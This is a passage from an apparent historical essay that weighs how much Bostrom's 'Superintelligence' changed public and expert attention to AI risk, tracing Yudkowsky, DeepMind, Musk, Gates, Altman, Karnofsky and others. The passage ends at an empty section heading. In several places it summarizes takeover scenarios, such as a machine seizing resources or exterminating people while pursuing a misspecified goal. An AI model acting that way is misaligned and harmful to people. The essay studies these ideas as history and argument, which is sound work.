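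He also saw AlphaGo's success as support for his side in two disputes. In reply to Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars, he joked that Mars had become overpopulated only five months after the first person landed. Against Robin Hanson, who expected many groups to share in progress, he noted that one company with a big insight had overtaken the makers of every other Go program without trading or collaborating with them.

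Then Lee won the fourth game. Yudkowsky added a note saying that this at least partly invalidated his essay, because some of AlphaGo's odd moves had been plain mistakes. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs". It may have been only somewhat better than Lee, which would fit the 4–1 score. AlphaGo's later match against Ke Jie fits Yudkowsky's original account better. AlphaGo won all three games, the first by half a point, the smallest possible margin.

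### What the sceptics replied

Some of the strongest objections to Yudkowsky's argument came from his own website, LessWrong. In a discussion of the announcement there, one commenter replied that people could have argued the same thing when programs beat the best players at checkers or chess, and those victories had not led to AGI. Go is also an unusually convenient problem because both players can see the whole board, chance plays no part, and a program can produce millions of practice games by playing itself. Real-life problems lack these advantages. Someone who wants to predict the American economy can't replay it a million times, and data from the 1950s may no longer apply.

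Another commenter went further, arguing that a neural network could now beat people at any well-specified task if it had sufficient training data. When the others pressed him on the word "sufficient", he admitted that nobody knew how much data a given task would need. Much of the disagreement was about this need for data. AlphaGo was an important step towards AGI if most of what people do can be turned into something like a game with plentiful data, but it showed much less if people rely mainly on their ability to learn from one or two examples.

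Professional researchers made similar points. Oren Etzioni noted that medical uses pose different problems from games, according to Behind the Black's *What next for the computer Go program?*, another post quoting *Nature*. Yoshua Bengio thought that a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games might never beat the best players. But DeepMind soon built AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone and within hours played better than any person.

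Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* found no genuinely new insight in AlphaGo's algorithms and credited the win to familiar methods, superb engineering and fairly standard hardware. That explanation was meant to make the result less impressive, but it also gives a reason to expect faster progress. If 20 people could beat the forecasts by ten years with familiar methods, other teams might do the same on other problems without a breakthrough.

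These sceptics could accept that AI was advancing quickly and still dispute how much success at a game showed about general intelligence. They said little about whether people could control a generally intelligent machine. AlphaGo's victories could not settle that question, because AlphaGo was doing what its makers wanted when it won.

### Kissinger and the talk he nearly skipped

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, is the best-known person to trace his concern about AI to AlphaGo. *How the Enlightenment Ends* (Kissinger, 2018) describes how he was about to leave a conference before a session on AI, but stayed when he heard the opening. The speaker described a program that had learned Go by playing against itself and would soon challenge the world's champions. Kissinger wondered whether people might share the fate of the Incas, who had faced a Spanish culture they could not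 understand.

Kissinger later gave the wrong year for the conference. The Tech's *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019) reports him saying that it took place in 2016 and that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief, had urged him to attend the talk. Fortune (2023) also gives 2016 and identifies the conference as the Bilderberg meeting, a private gathering of politicians and business leaders. But in 2018 Kissinger wrote that it had happened three years earlier and that AlphaGo's famous victories followed in the months after the speech, which fits the Bilderberg meeting of June 2015. DW listed AI among that meeting's topics, Digital Journal's *Never mind the G7 or Davos, it's Bilderberg time* named both Kissinger and Schmidt among the guests, and Truthdig's *What We Know (and Don't Know) About This Year's Bilderberg Meeting* mentioned a vice-president of DeepMind.

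If so, Kissinger's concern began nine months before the Seoul match, and before Fan Hui's defeat, and came from what DeepMind was telling influential people in private. His essay doesn't mention Bostrom's book, and nothing in it suggests that he needed the book to become concerned.

AI risk was only part of what he feared. He warned that a machine might misinterpret its instructions and that small deviations could grow into catastrophe, which is close to Russell's argument. But he wrote more about AI changing how people think, and about machines reaching conclusions that nobody could explain. He published the essay in 2018, too late to have contributed to the change in attention of 2014–2016.

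### Where the coverage got its words

The book and the warnings of 2014–15 might have helped journalists connect Go with human extinction. Hawking and Musk had made the idea familiar, and Bostrom had explained why a very capable machine could be dangerous without being hostile. A reporter who knew his argument might have noticed, as Yudkowsky did, that AlphaGo pursued victory in ways spectators did not expect.

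But the coverage drew more on films. Michigan Public mentioned the *Terminator* series and decades of science fiction about machines taking over, and *Gizmodo* joked about an inevitable robot takeover. Journalists had used such images for years and would have had them without Bostrom. At the January press conference on AlphaGo, *The Guardian* asked Hassabis about DeepMind's safety board, but the board was public knowledge before the book came out, so that question didn't depend on the book either.

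The warnings of 2014 probably influenced how people understood the match more than the book did. *Us vs. Them* cites the BBC's report of Hawking's warning, the British Science Association's poll and a 2005 book by Ray Kurzweil, but not *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky's essay used the paperclip example, but that example is older than the book. Without the book, the match would still have drawn its huge audience, the jokes about robots and the trillion won of investment, but readers would have had fewer explanations of why a machine that was good at Go might lead to a dangerous one.

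## How far the channels depended on Bostrom and on one another

DeepMind would have played its Go matches without *Superintelligence*, and most of the first warnings about AI came before the book. But Bostrom had been writing about dangerous machines since the 1990s, and many of the people who gave those warnings knew him and one another. The table compares the six cases. It dates each person's concern from their earliest clear text or public statement, because memories of when they began to worry are less reliable.

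| Case | First dated sign of concern | Main audience | Independent of the book? | Independent of Bostrom's other work and contacts? | Independent of the other channels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2001, *Creating Friendly AI* | A few technology leaders and donors | Yes | Partly: the two were arguing about AI by 1998 | Mostly: the others borrowed from him |
| DeepMind's founders | 2008, Legg's thesis | Technology leaders, then the press | Yes | Probably | No: Yudkowsky influenced Legg and helped the company find money |
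| Russell | November 2013, London talk (as he later recalled it); February 2014, GiveWell's notes of a conversation | AI researchers | Yes | Partly: he used Bostrom's paperclip example | Partly: he advised CSER and worked with FLI |
| The op-ed | April 2014 | The press | Yes | Partly: it recommended Bostrom's institute | No: it was an FLI project |
| Musk | June 2014, CNBC interview | The press, technology leaders and funders | His first worry was, but his later arguments probably weren't | Unclear: the two talked before the book came out | No: Hassabis had warned him |
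| AlphaGo | None (DeepMind announced it in January 2016) | The press | Yes | Yes | Partly: DeepMind built it |

### Bostrom before the book

Bostrom joined the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, while a graduate student in London, as Khatchadourian (2015) recounts in his *New Yorker* profile *The Doomsday Invention*. *A double feature on the Extropians* names Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson among the list's other prominent members. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, two of the main people worried about AI, therefore came from the same online group as Hanson, one of their sharpest critics. Bostrom wrote his first paper on superintelligence in the 1990s, mainly for readers like the list's members.

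In December 1998 Bostrom used the list to dispute Yudkowsky's belief that a superintelligence would discover what was right and act on it. "I am not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral," he wrote. He thought a very intelligent machine might recognise what was good and still have no motive to do it, which is an early version of the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky, who was 19, did not change his mind. His doubts began about two years later, and he attributed them to other things, so it is unclear whether Bostrom's objection helped. Bostrom also told him that he hoped to spend the Christmas holiday writing a paper on how to control a superintelligence, fifteen and a half years before the book came out.

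AI was not yet Bostrom's main worry when he wrote *Existential Risks* (2002), which introduced that term for dangers that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He ranked the possible causes of sudden extinction roughly by how likely he thought them, and put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He gave it one paragraph, about a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator to solve a mathematical problem, and referred readers to Yudkowsky for more.

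The paperclip paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), covers the danger in more detail but ends by recommending that superintelligence be built "with great care, as soon as possible". Bostrom expected people to develop dangerous nanotechnology at some point. If it came before superintelligence, they would have to survive both, whereas a friendly superintelligence that came first could protect them from nanotechnology. His advice was closer to what DeepMind's founders later tried to do than to the fable of the sparrows that opens *Superintelligence*.

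Bostrom's institute probably did more for the subject than his early papers. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with money from the technology millionaire James Martin, and directed it until 2024, according to Bostrom's *CV*. FHI could offer people paid work on AI risk at an old and famous university, and MIRI could not. Bostrom also spoke at the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford in 2006, and helped bring Yudkowsky's work to academic readers. With the astronomer Milan Ćirković he edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the Oxford University Press book that included Yudkowsky's chapter on AI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) then wrote *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* for a Cambridge University Press handbook.

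### Who saw the argument early

In the acknowledgements to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thanks 60 people for "extensive discussions". They include Yudkowsky, Hassabis, Legg, Russell, Musk and Tegmark, as well as Tallinn, Price and Rees, who founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Hawking, Wilczek and Altman are not on the list.

Bostrom separately thanks eleven people for "especially detailed comments", which is stronger evidence of reading a draft than discussing the subject is. They include Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI; Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the institute's 2010 statement; and Daniel Dewey and Anders Sandberg of FHI. Another was the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, but several of the others worked with Bostrom or for MIRI, so most of the known readers of the drafts were probably worried about AI already. Dewey later took some of this thinking to AI researchers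 when he co-wrote the research priorities that accompanied the open letter from Puerto Rico.

Russell, Rees and Tegmark also endorsed the book, in comments that the Future of Humanity Institute put on its website. Russell wrote that it "marks the beginning of a new era", and Amazon was quoting him by 11 September 2014. Publishers usually collect such comments before they print a book, so the three may well have read advance copies in the first half of the year, when Russell and Tegmark were preparing their op-ed. Tegmark wrote in his endorsement, as in the op-ed, that superhuman AI might be both the biggest event in human history and the last. However, Russell had told his London audience much the same in November 2013, so that line in the op-ed need not have come from Bostrom's manuscript.

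Bostrom described his writing process as "fairly permeable" and said that many of the ideas from it had already become part of a wider conversation. The baseline assumes that he still shows his friends what he has written, so publication may have changed little for the people he thanked. Newspaper readers and most AI researchers did not have access to his unpublished work.

Musk had talked to Bostrom before the book went to press, but in June 2014 he could only mention *Terminator* to CNBC and say "I don't know". *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (Newcomb, 2014) reported on 4 August that Musk had read the book, and by October he was making Bostrom's argument. Perhaps their discussion had been short or about something else. But if Bostrom had explained his argument to Musk in person without lasting effect, the book probably influenced Musk in a way that the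 conversation had not.

### What Bostrom took from others

Bostrom writes that Irving Good may have been the first to set out the essentials of the argument, in 1965. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" for machines designing ever better machines.

Bostrom drew more on Yudkowsky. The book's bibliography lists nine works by Yudkowsky alone, dated 2001 to 2013, and Bostrom spends about six pages on Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more. Bostrom's account of convergent goals largely overlaps with Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper, but Omohundro has no entry in the index, so a count of index entries would miss him.

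Bostrom did more than repackage other people's ideas, chiefly Yudkowsky's. The 1998 exchange shows that he was right about the relation between intelligence and morality before Yudkowsky was. Khatchadourian fairly describes him as bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the margins of academic thought. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that "cranks" had traditionally occupied the subject.

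Russell borrowed from Bostrom openly. In his January 2015 essay for Edge, he called the paperclip example well known and credited Omohundro, Bostrom and others with explaining how capable machines with the wrong values might end the human species. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute went further and announced that Russell's earlier Edge comment, about myths and moonshine, described "FHI's position". That comment includes the point about self-preservation, but its central argument, about the variables an objective leaves out, was Russell's own.

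### A chain and a cluster

Much of the concern passed from person to person. Legg heard Yudkowsky speak in 2000, Hassabis came to share Legg's concern around 2009, and Hassabis alarmed Musk in 2012 or 2013. Musk then warned Larry Page and President Obama about the danger. Peter Thiel, who had invested in both DeepMind and SpaceX, helped connect these people.

None of the steps from Legg to Musk clearly needed Bostrom, but several might have failed without Yudkowsky. Legg would probably still have worried about AI without him, since he had read Kurzweil and knew the mathematics of agents that pursue arbitrary rewards. But Legg and Hassabis might have found funding later, or from someone who did not know Musk.

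The people behind the op-ed were more of a cluster than a chain. Tallinn was at the centre of the cluster, having co-founded both CSER and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). His ties to the Singularity Institute and DeepMind also connected it to the chain.

In a small field, it is easy to find connections that don't show influence. Bostrom's 2002 paper cites an article that Wilczek had co-written twenty years earlier, but this is no evidence that Wilczek had heard of Bostrom, let alone that he signed the op-ed because of Bostrom. People with real connections also disagreed. In October 2014 Musk called for regulation of AI, and a month later Russell wrote that nobody in his field was "calling for regulation of basic research". They may have learned some of their arguments from the same people, but each had thought about the problem for himself.

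### What six linked channels are worth

Suppose six channels each have a 50% chance of bringing AI risk to the public within two years. If the channels are independent, the chance that all six fail is 0.5⁶, or 1 in 64, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98.4%.

Now suppose that all six depend on the same root, such as one donor or one mailing list. The root has a 60% chance of surviving. If it fails, every channel fails, and if it survives, each channel has a 5 in 6 chance of success. Taken alone, each channel looks exactly as promising as before, because 0.6 × 5/6 is 50%. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now

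0.6 × (1 − (1/6)⁶) ≈ 60%

The chance that at least one of these six linked channels would have worked is about 60%, the same as for 1.3 independent channels with a 50% chance each (1 − 0.5^1.3 is about 0.6). A seventh channel from the same root would add almost nothing, while an independent one with a 50% chance would raise the total to 80%.

The channels fall somewhere between these extremes, and nobody knows the true percentages. Legg, for instance, had a route to AI risk through his own mathematics. But Musk, DeepMind, the op-ed and the Puerto Rico conference did not represent four separate groups of people who noticed the danger independently.

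### Sources outside the network

An unconnected source adds a lot in the example, and the source furthest from Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tallinn may be the panel that the AI society AAAI held in 2009. Eric Horvitz, who founded the panel, had known Good and remembered him as a funny man who called many of his own thoughts "partly baked ideas". Horvitz told Khatchadourian that people outside the field were now studying Good's paper like a Bible, and that researchers ought to find out whether there was anything in it.

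So even this panel was partly a response to the network. Khatchadourian writes that its members worried about reacting to "a perception of urgency", which he traces largely to transhumanists, whose movement included the Extropians. A few members took the danger seriously, but most of the others were sceptical. David McAllester, who led the group on long-term questions and was among those few, said he would be uncomfortable claiming to be 99% certain that people were safe for fifty years.

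Progress in AI depended much less on the network. In an October 2014 interview, Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that it would take at least another twenty years of basic research before machines could describe the content of a picture. The next month, Google announced a program that wrote captions for photographs. AlphaGo was less independent of the network, because DeepMind had started with money from Thiel and Tallinn, but its methods built on work by researchers across the field.

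The sources furthest from the network also contained the least concern about AI risk. The AAAI panel downplayed the danger. Programs that played Go or captioned photographs made powerful AI seem closer, but someone still had to explain why it might be dangerous, and most of the people doing that in 2014 had ties to the network.

Russell comes closest to being an exception. In 1995, a year before Bostrom joined the Extropians, he and Norvig asked in print what would happen if AI succeeded. A researcher alarmed by deep learning could also have started from older warnings by Turing or Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and Wiener doubted that a machine could be both completely intelligent and completely obedient. Without the network, AI researchers would probably still have taken up the problem eventually,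 but perhaps not by 2016.

### Did the shared roots still matter in July 2014?

A good objection to all this is that the baseline removes only the book, and by July 2014 the shared roots had already had their effect. Yudkowsky had given his talk, Tallinn had funded his institutes, Google owned DeepMind and Musk was worried. In the example, if the root has survived, the chance that at least one of the six linked channels succeeds is 1 − (1/6)⁶, or 99.998%, which is higher than the 98.4% for six separate channels.

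This objection is mostly right about the book's effect. The possibility that Legg might have missed a talk in 2000 is no reason to lower an estimate of attention in 2015. The objection fails only to the extent that, after July 2014, the channels still shared a weakness that could have stopped several of them at once and that the book helped to fix.

The channels' most likely shared weakness was the poor reputation of AI risk as a subject. In February 2014 Russell told GiveWell that his colleagues associated it with science fiction and a fringe. If a serious book from a university press made the subject more respectable, it helped Musk, FLI and Russell at once. Without the book, all three would have been somewhat weaker, and none could fully have made up for the others.

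But the network had more respectable members than Bostrom. Khatchadourian writes that when people like Rees began to speak for the other institutes, this gave the ideas in Bostrom's book an extra gloss of respectability. Hawking and Russell had lent their names to the subject before the book went on sale. The book may have made it easier for an editor or a professor to take AI risk seriously, but they would have had other reasons to do so.

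Funding was another weakness the channels shared. FLI depended on Tallinn's money at first, and Musk funded almost all of its first research grants. The book may have influenced the size or timing of Musk's gift, so without it the grants would have been less certain than the conference, which FLI could have held without him.

The shared roots matter far more if the question is what would have happened without Bostrom himself, rather than just without his book. If he had chosen another subject in 1996, the chain from Yudkowsky to Musk might still have formed. But Dewey and Sandberg would have needed another employer, and Yudkowsky would have had a harder time getting his work into academic books.

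## What readers of Superintelligence say it changed

Many of Bostrom's friends knew his argument before the book came out in July 2014, so readers outside his circle are better evidence of what the book changed. Several of those readers had money or influence, and some left a record of what they thought before they read it.

### Oxford's case for the book

The University of Oxford made the fullest case for the book's influence in its submission to the 2021 assessment of British research, where it had an interest in claiming as much as it could. *Superintelligence* was a *New York Times* bestseller, and by the end of 2020 it had sold more than 250,000 copies and been published in 31 languages. Oxford also claimed that the book had reached over 7 million people, a figure that seems to come from Bostrom's TED talk of March 2015, which had 4.8 million views on TED's website and 2.2 million on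 YouTube by October 2020. Some people will have watched the talk twice, and most viewers can't have read the book, since the talk had 28 views for every copy sold. Neither total shows how many people Bostrom had reached by 2016.

Dated press coverage is more useful than readers' own accounts. *The Economist* covered the book in August 2014, the BBC interviewed Bostrom on *HARDtalk* in September 2015, and the *New Yorker* profiled him that November. Without the book, editors would have had less reason to give him so much space, though they might have given some of it to Russell or Musk instead.

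Oxford also collected comments from dozens of readers who had written online that the book changed their view of AI risk. One said it made them want to change fields and work on the control problem. These readers had all chosen to post, so their comments can't be used to estimate how common such readers were.

The evidence on policy is mostly about testimony from Bostrom's institute rather than the book. A committee of MPs recommended a standing commission on AI after a member of the institute testified in March 2016, and a House of Lords committee recommended more funding for doctorates in AI after Bostrom testified in 2017. The institute would have had experts to testify without the book, and funding more AI doctorates is not a response to AI risk.

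Oxford's best evidence is that Holden Karnofsky, the chief executive of Open Philanthropy, named *Superintelligence* among his reasons for taking AI risk seriously. Open Philanthropy had committed about $115 million to projects on that risk since 2015. But Karnofsky gave the book an unusual role.

### Bill Gates agreed with Musk first

Oxford listed Gates and Musk as the book's leading endorsers. Musk had recommended it on Twitter in August 2014. Gates first made his concern widely known in January 2015, when he told Reddit users that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to be useful for many jobs at first and to become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later. In the remarks quoted in the BBC's *Microsoft's Bill Gates insists AI is a threat*, he agrees with "Elon Musk and some others" and does not mention Bostrom.

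Gates was contradicting Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's main research laboratory and had set up the AAAI panel on AI's long-term future. Horvitz had said he fundamentally didn't think people would lose control of AI, so Gates had not taken his view from the AI expert he could most easily have asked.

Two months later, Gates appeared with Musk at the Boao Forum in China and brought up the book himself (China Daily, 2015). He said he would "highly recommend" it (CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artificial Intelligence*, 2015). *Gates & Musk discuss AI* (Tegmark, 2015) quotes Gates's complaint about people who dismissed the problem: "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" In 2016 Gates recommended the book again at the Code Conference, a meeting for technology executives, along with *The Master Algorithm*, Pedro Domingos's book on machine learning.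 He also called AI "the holy grail" (World Economic Forum's *These are the 2 books we should all read to understand AI*, 2016).

Gates praised the book in these remarks, but he didn't say it had changed his mind. He might have read it before January 2015, or picked it up because he was already worried. His estimate of "a few decades" is closer to the survey in Bostrom's book than to Musk's five or ten years, but many other people were also thinking in decades. It is easier to believe that Gates influenced other readers. An executive who had never heard of Bostrom could have heard Gates say, three times in about sixteen months, either that AI was worth worrying about or that Bostrom was worth reading on it.

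### Sam Altman before and after

Altman wrote about AI on his blog before and after the book came out. In a February 2014 post called *AI*, he described telling a friend that AI was the trend most worth watching. He thought AGI might work, and that if it did, it would be the biggest development in technology ever. He was most puzzled by how a program could come to want anything. He suggested people might prefer not to build machines that were conscious in this sense, and hoped computers would become very good at doing while people became very good at thinking. He did not mention extinction or loss of control.

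A year later, in a very different tone, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He argued that a machine could wipe people out for their resources without being evil, much as people wash their hands without wishing the bacteria harm. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic.

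The argument about resources is in *Superintelligence* and missing from Altman's earlier post, so the book is a likely source. Yudkowsky is another possible source, since he had made the same point years before and Altman later credited him with getting people interested in AGI. Altman also drew on his time as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, where he had learned that programs often reach their targets in ways nobody predicted. Russell was making a similar point to AI researchers.

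Much happened between the two posts besides the book. Musk and Hawking had made headlines, and Altman began the second part of his 2015 essay by noting how much people had lately discussed the dangers (*Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*). He had planned to write only that part, on what to do about the dangers, but when he showed drafts to a few people, he realised that he first had to explain why anyone should be afraid. Some of the people he consulted evidently did not take the danger for granted, more than seven months after Bostrom's book came out.

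The book probably did more to make Altman afraid of AGI than to make him interested in it. *Sam Altman says he 'stalked' his OpenAI cofounder* (Dyos, 2025) quotes him saying that people were afraid to talk to him in 2014 because he wanted to start an AGI effort. He may have the year wrong, since he proposed the laboratory to Musk only in May 2015, but the February 2014 post shows that he was already interested.

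### Karnofsky and the missing rebuttal

Karnofsky explained his change of mind in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and at greater length in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He already thought AI could be dangerous before *Superintelligence* was published. He had heard about AI risk in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, and in 2010 he wrote on the GiveWell blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off.

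Karnofsky doubted the Singularity Institute's account of the danger and its plan for dealing with it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he developed the objection he had put to Jaan Tallinn, that an AGI could be a "tool" that only recommends actions rather than an "agent" that carries them out. Nearly all software could run as a tool, so he wondered why AGI should be different.

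Karnofsky also thought the institute's solution would fail. Even if its staff designed an AGI with a "Friendly" goal, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people checked the argument that it was safe, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complicated plans usually go wrong when nobody can test them first. He declined to recommend the institute to donors.

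But he gave the most weight to the fact that hardly any experts endorsed the institute's ideas. He assumed that computer scientists had a strong counterargument, perhaps the one about tools, and weren't bothering to publish it. He became less sure of this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and often had no particular reason for dismissing it. In June 2014, a month before the book came out, he wrote that his best guess was that experts were neglecting a real problem, and that if so, he hoped to make it a priority.

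Karnofsky had skimmed *Superintelligence* before its release. He thought its message was very similar to the one MIRI had been spreading without much success, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan the book, and was astonished when they didn't. Public figures praised it, and Russell agreed that value alignment was a real problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Friends in the field told him many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He called the book's publication and the reaction to it his "most dramatic update" on whether experts had a good reply.

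So the book changed Karnofsky's mind mainly by failing to attract the rebuttal he expected. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that in June 2014 he gave a 40% chance that experts had a strong counterargument. If they had one, there was a 20% chance that a famous book would come out without anyone producing it. If they didn't, there was an 80% chance of the same silence, allowing for some bad argument that he might have found convincing. After the silence, the chance that a strong counterargument exists is

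(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 14%

The Puerto Rico conference gave him a second test of the same idea, which he called "another major update". If it was as informative as the first, it would have lowered the 14% to 4%. Without the book, the conference would have taken him from 40% to 14%. By these numbers, he would still have changed his mind in early 2015, but less firmly. The two tests were less independent than this calculation assumes, because Russell took part in both and some guests in Puerto Rico had probably read Bostrom.

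Karnofsky also changed his mind for reasons that did not depend on the book. He learned more about reinforcement learning, which made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools, and about deep learning, which made it seem harder to see how a system reached its conclusions. He also thought that MIRI had become better run. The book's success even gave him a reason not to make grants, because he worried that with so much attention and Musk's money the field no longer needed him. It took him much of 2015 to decide that the field still did.

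### How people found their way in

Gates, Altman and Karnofsky are unusual people. Surveys cover more people, but the available ones are about effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of those who now work on AI risk entered the field through that movement.

In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people who were working on the long-term future, or might do so, and classified how each had first encountered effective altruism or related ideas, such as Yudkowsky's writing on rationality and Bostrom's on existential risk. The median year of first contact was 2015, so the timing was about right for the book to have introduced them.

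Of the 217 people, about nine (4%) named a class at school or university, and fewer than that named any of Bostrom's work. The most common introduction was through a friend, partner or relative, and 79 people (36%) described another person as playing some part.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, a larger survey of the movement, found similar results. Its respondents had most often first heard of the movement through personal contacts (16.3%), followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours (12.8%). A somewhat larger share of Open Philanthropy's respondents had arrived through LessWrong or through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky published free online.

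These answers understate the book's effect for two reasons. The source that introduces someone to an idea is often not the one that persuades them. Someone who heard about effective altruism from a friend in 2013 may have started to worry about AI after reading Bostrom in 2015. The book also reached people second-hand. Some respondents named Tim Urban's blog Wait But Why, whose posts on superhuman AI drew on Bostrom and Kurzweil, and a friend who explained the danger may have learned about it from the book.

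Open Philanthropy tried to avoid the first problem by asking people what had most increased their positive impact and what they thought of 34 organisations, publications and meeting places. No item on the list received more than 10% of the total credit, which makes it unlikely that one book recruited most of the field. But Open Philanthropy chose its respondents because they seemed likely to do valuable work, so we can learn from their answers about the people who joined the small groups, but very little about journalists, professors or executives.

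### Why Barrat's book did less

James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* gave general readers much the same warning nine months before Bostrom did. Musk recommended both books, but Gates, Altman and Karnofsky singled out Bostrom's. In his review of *Superintelligence*, Brundage mentioned Barrat's book only as an example of earlier journalistic books. Yudkowsky had tried to bring the argument to a wide readership even earlier, in his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

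| Work | Date | Who wrote about AI | Publisher | Space given to AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Catastrophic Risks* | 2008 | Yudkowsky, in a book Bostrom co-edited | Oxford University Press | One chapter |
| *Our Final Invention* | October 2013 | Barrat, a documentary film-maker | Thomas Dunne Books, New York | The whole book |
| *Superintelligence* | July 2014 | Bostrom, an Oxford professor | Oxford University Press | The whole book |

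Publication by a university press can't have been enough by itself to spread concern about AI risk, because Oxford University Press had also published *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008, with Bostrom's name on the cover. That book came out before deep learning's successes, when few people expected much from AI, and it covered AI alongside pandemics, asteroids and nuclear war.

Timing explains less in Barrat's case. His book came out three months before Google bought DeepMind, but it was still on sale when Hawking and Musk gave their warnings. Reporters who wanted a book on the subject in May 2014 could have used his. Newspapers mostly review new books, though, and *Superintelligence* was new that summer, when editors first looked for one.

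The difference in standing between Barrat and Bostrom probably mattered more. Barrat was a film-maker reporting other people's fears, and AI researchers could safely ignore him. An Oxford professor whose book Russell and Martin Rees had praised was harder to ignore. Karnofsky's reasoning depends on this difference, because if experts had not answered a film-maker's book, he would have learned almost nothing about whether they had a rebuttal. The endorsements came partly from Bostrom's standing and friendships, so they weren't a wholly separate advantage.

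The effect of depth is the hardest to judge. A researcher who wanted to test the argument needed the rigour that Brundage praised. But most people who heard of Superintelligence never read it, and for them its thickness and publisher may have had the same effect as its contents. Three books that differ in so many ways are too few to show which difference mattered most. Comparing them does suggest that Barrat's book would not have filled the gap if Bostrom's had not appeared. The next books by writers of Bostrom's standing were Tegmark's in 2017 and Russell's in 2019.

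### Respectability as the main product

If standing mattered so much, *Superintelligence* may have changed what people were willing to say more than what they knew. The blogger Scott Alexander takes this view in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Russell's *Human Compatible*. He values Russell's book partly "as an artifact", physical proof that top scientists think AI safety is worth writing books about. He writes that *Superintelligence* had served that purpose before, but it was older by then and its author was a philosopher.

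A reviewer for Doof Media went further and argued that the book's whole purpose was to give the field credibility. He had been worrying about superintelligence for a decade and remembered people edging away from him at parties. He thought Bostrom added nothing to Yudkowsky's ideas except an Oxford title. The book's long section on Robin Hanson's forecast of a society of simulated human minds fits awkwardly with the rest, and the reviewer suspected that Bostrom had included it because Hanson was a professor.

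This reviewer overstated his case. He listed Russell and Hawking among the people the book had influenced to speak up, though both had signed the op-ed before the book came out. He was also wrong to give Yudkowsky all the credit for the ideas, as Bostrom's 1998 exchange with Yudkowsky shows. But he knew the older literature well, and he still thought people's reception of the subject had changed dramatically.

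In Quillette's *'Superintelligence,' Ten Years On*, a sceptic finds the prospect of doom far-fetched but credits the book more than any other with moving AI safety from "silly" to "serious". He has no reason to flatter Bostrom, but he was writing ten years later and may remember the famous book while forgetting the warnings from Hawking and Musk and the Puerto Rico conference.

Ben Goertzel's replies are a small example of the change. In 2008 he argued with Yudkowsky in the comments under a blog post. In 2015 he spent 33 pages of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* on what he called Bostrom's "recent and celebrated book", and discussed Yudkowsky's ideas alongside it. The journal has always been friendly to futurists, so this was a modest gain in standing for Yudkowsky, but his ideas were discussed there partly because of Bostrom.

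Respectability also explains why people who already knew the argument could behave differently after July 2014. Karnofsky had met AI workers who avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious. A book from a university press on a colleague's desk makes it easier for such people to mention the argument at work, even if the argument is not new to them. Russell and the open letter from Puerto Rico could do the same, and probably did it better for AI researchers.

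### One kind of disaster

Some people who credit the book with making AI risk respectable also think that it tied the subject to an extreme story. Alexander calls it "unabashedly a weird book". Bostrom asks, for instance, what would happen if a machine put everyone in frozen storage to avoid technically killing them, or turned the whole Earth into computing hardware. Alexander could imagine his mother nodding along to Russell's book, in which Russell defends a much weaker claim, that machines will one day be more intelligent than people and that this might go badly. Russell's argument does not depend on a sudden leap in ability or swarms of tiny robots.

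The *Quillette* critic argues that a great deal has to go wrong for one machine to improve itself rapidly, gain a decisive lead over everyone else and then let humanity die. He also thinks Bostrom treats software too much like a person, since nothing in a program corresponds to desire. But a program can achieve a goal without desire, as AlphaGo did when it beat Lee Sedol. The critic concedes that a machine without feelings could in theory exterminate people while pursuing its goal, which is the case Bostrom was worried about.

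The same article shows how the story can spread without the reasoning. Bostrom's thesis allows for a superintelligence with good goals, but the writer takes "orthogonal" to mean that its goals would conflict with ours. A reader who misses this will think Bostrom assumed the disaster he was trying to explain.

Without the book, more of the discussion might have followed Russell's version, which engineers could accept more easily. But Yudkowsky and the Hawking op-ed had discussed runaway self-improvement before the book came out, and Bostrom did not rule out a slower rise.

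Many people who argued publicly about the book did not address its scenario. Brundage complained in 2015 of a run of opinion pieces that tried to refute Musk and Gates by listing what current AI could not do. But Bostrom was writing about machines that might be decades away and how long it would take to prepare for them.

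## How much earlier and larger the book made mainstream attention

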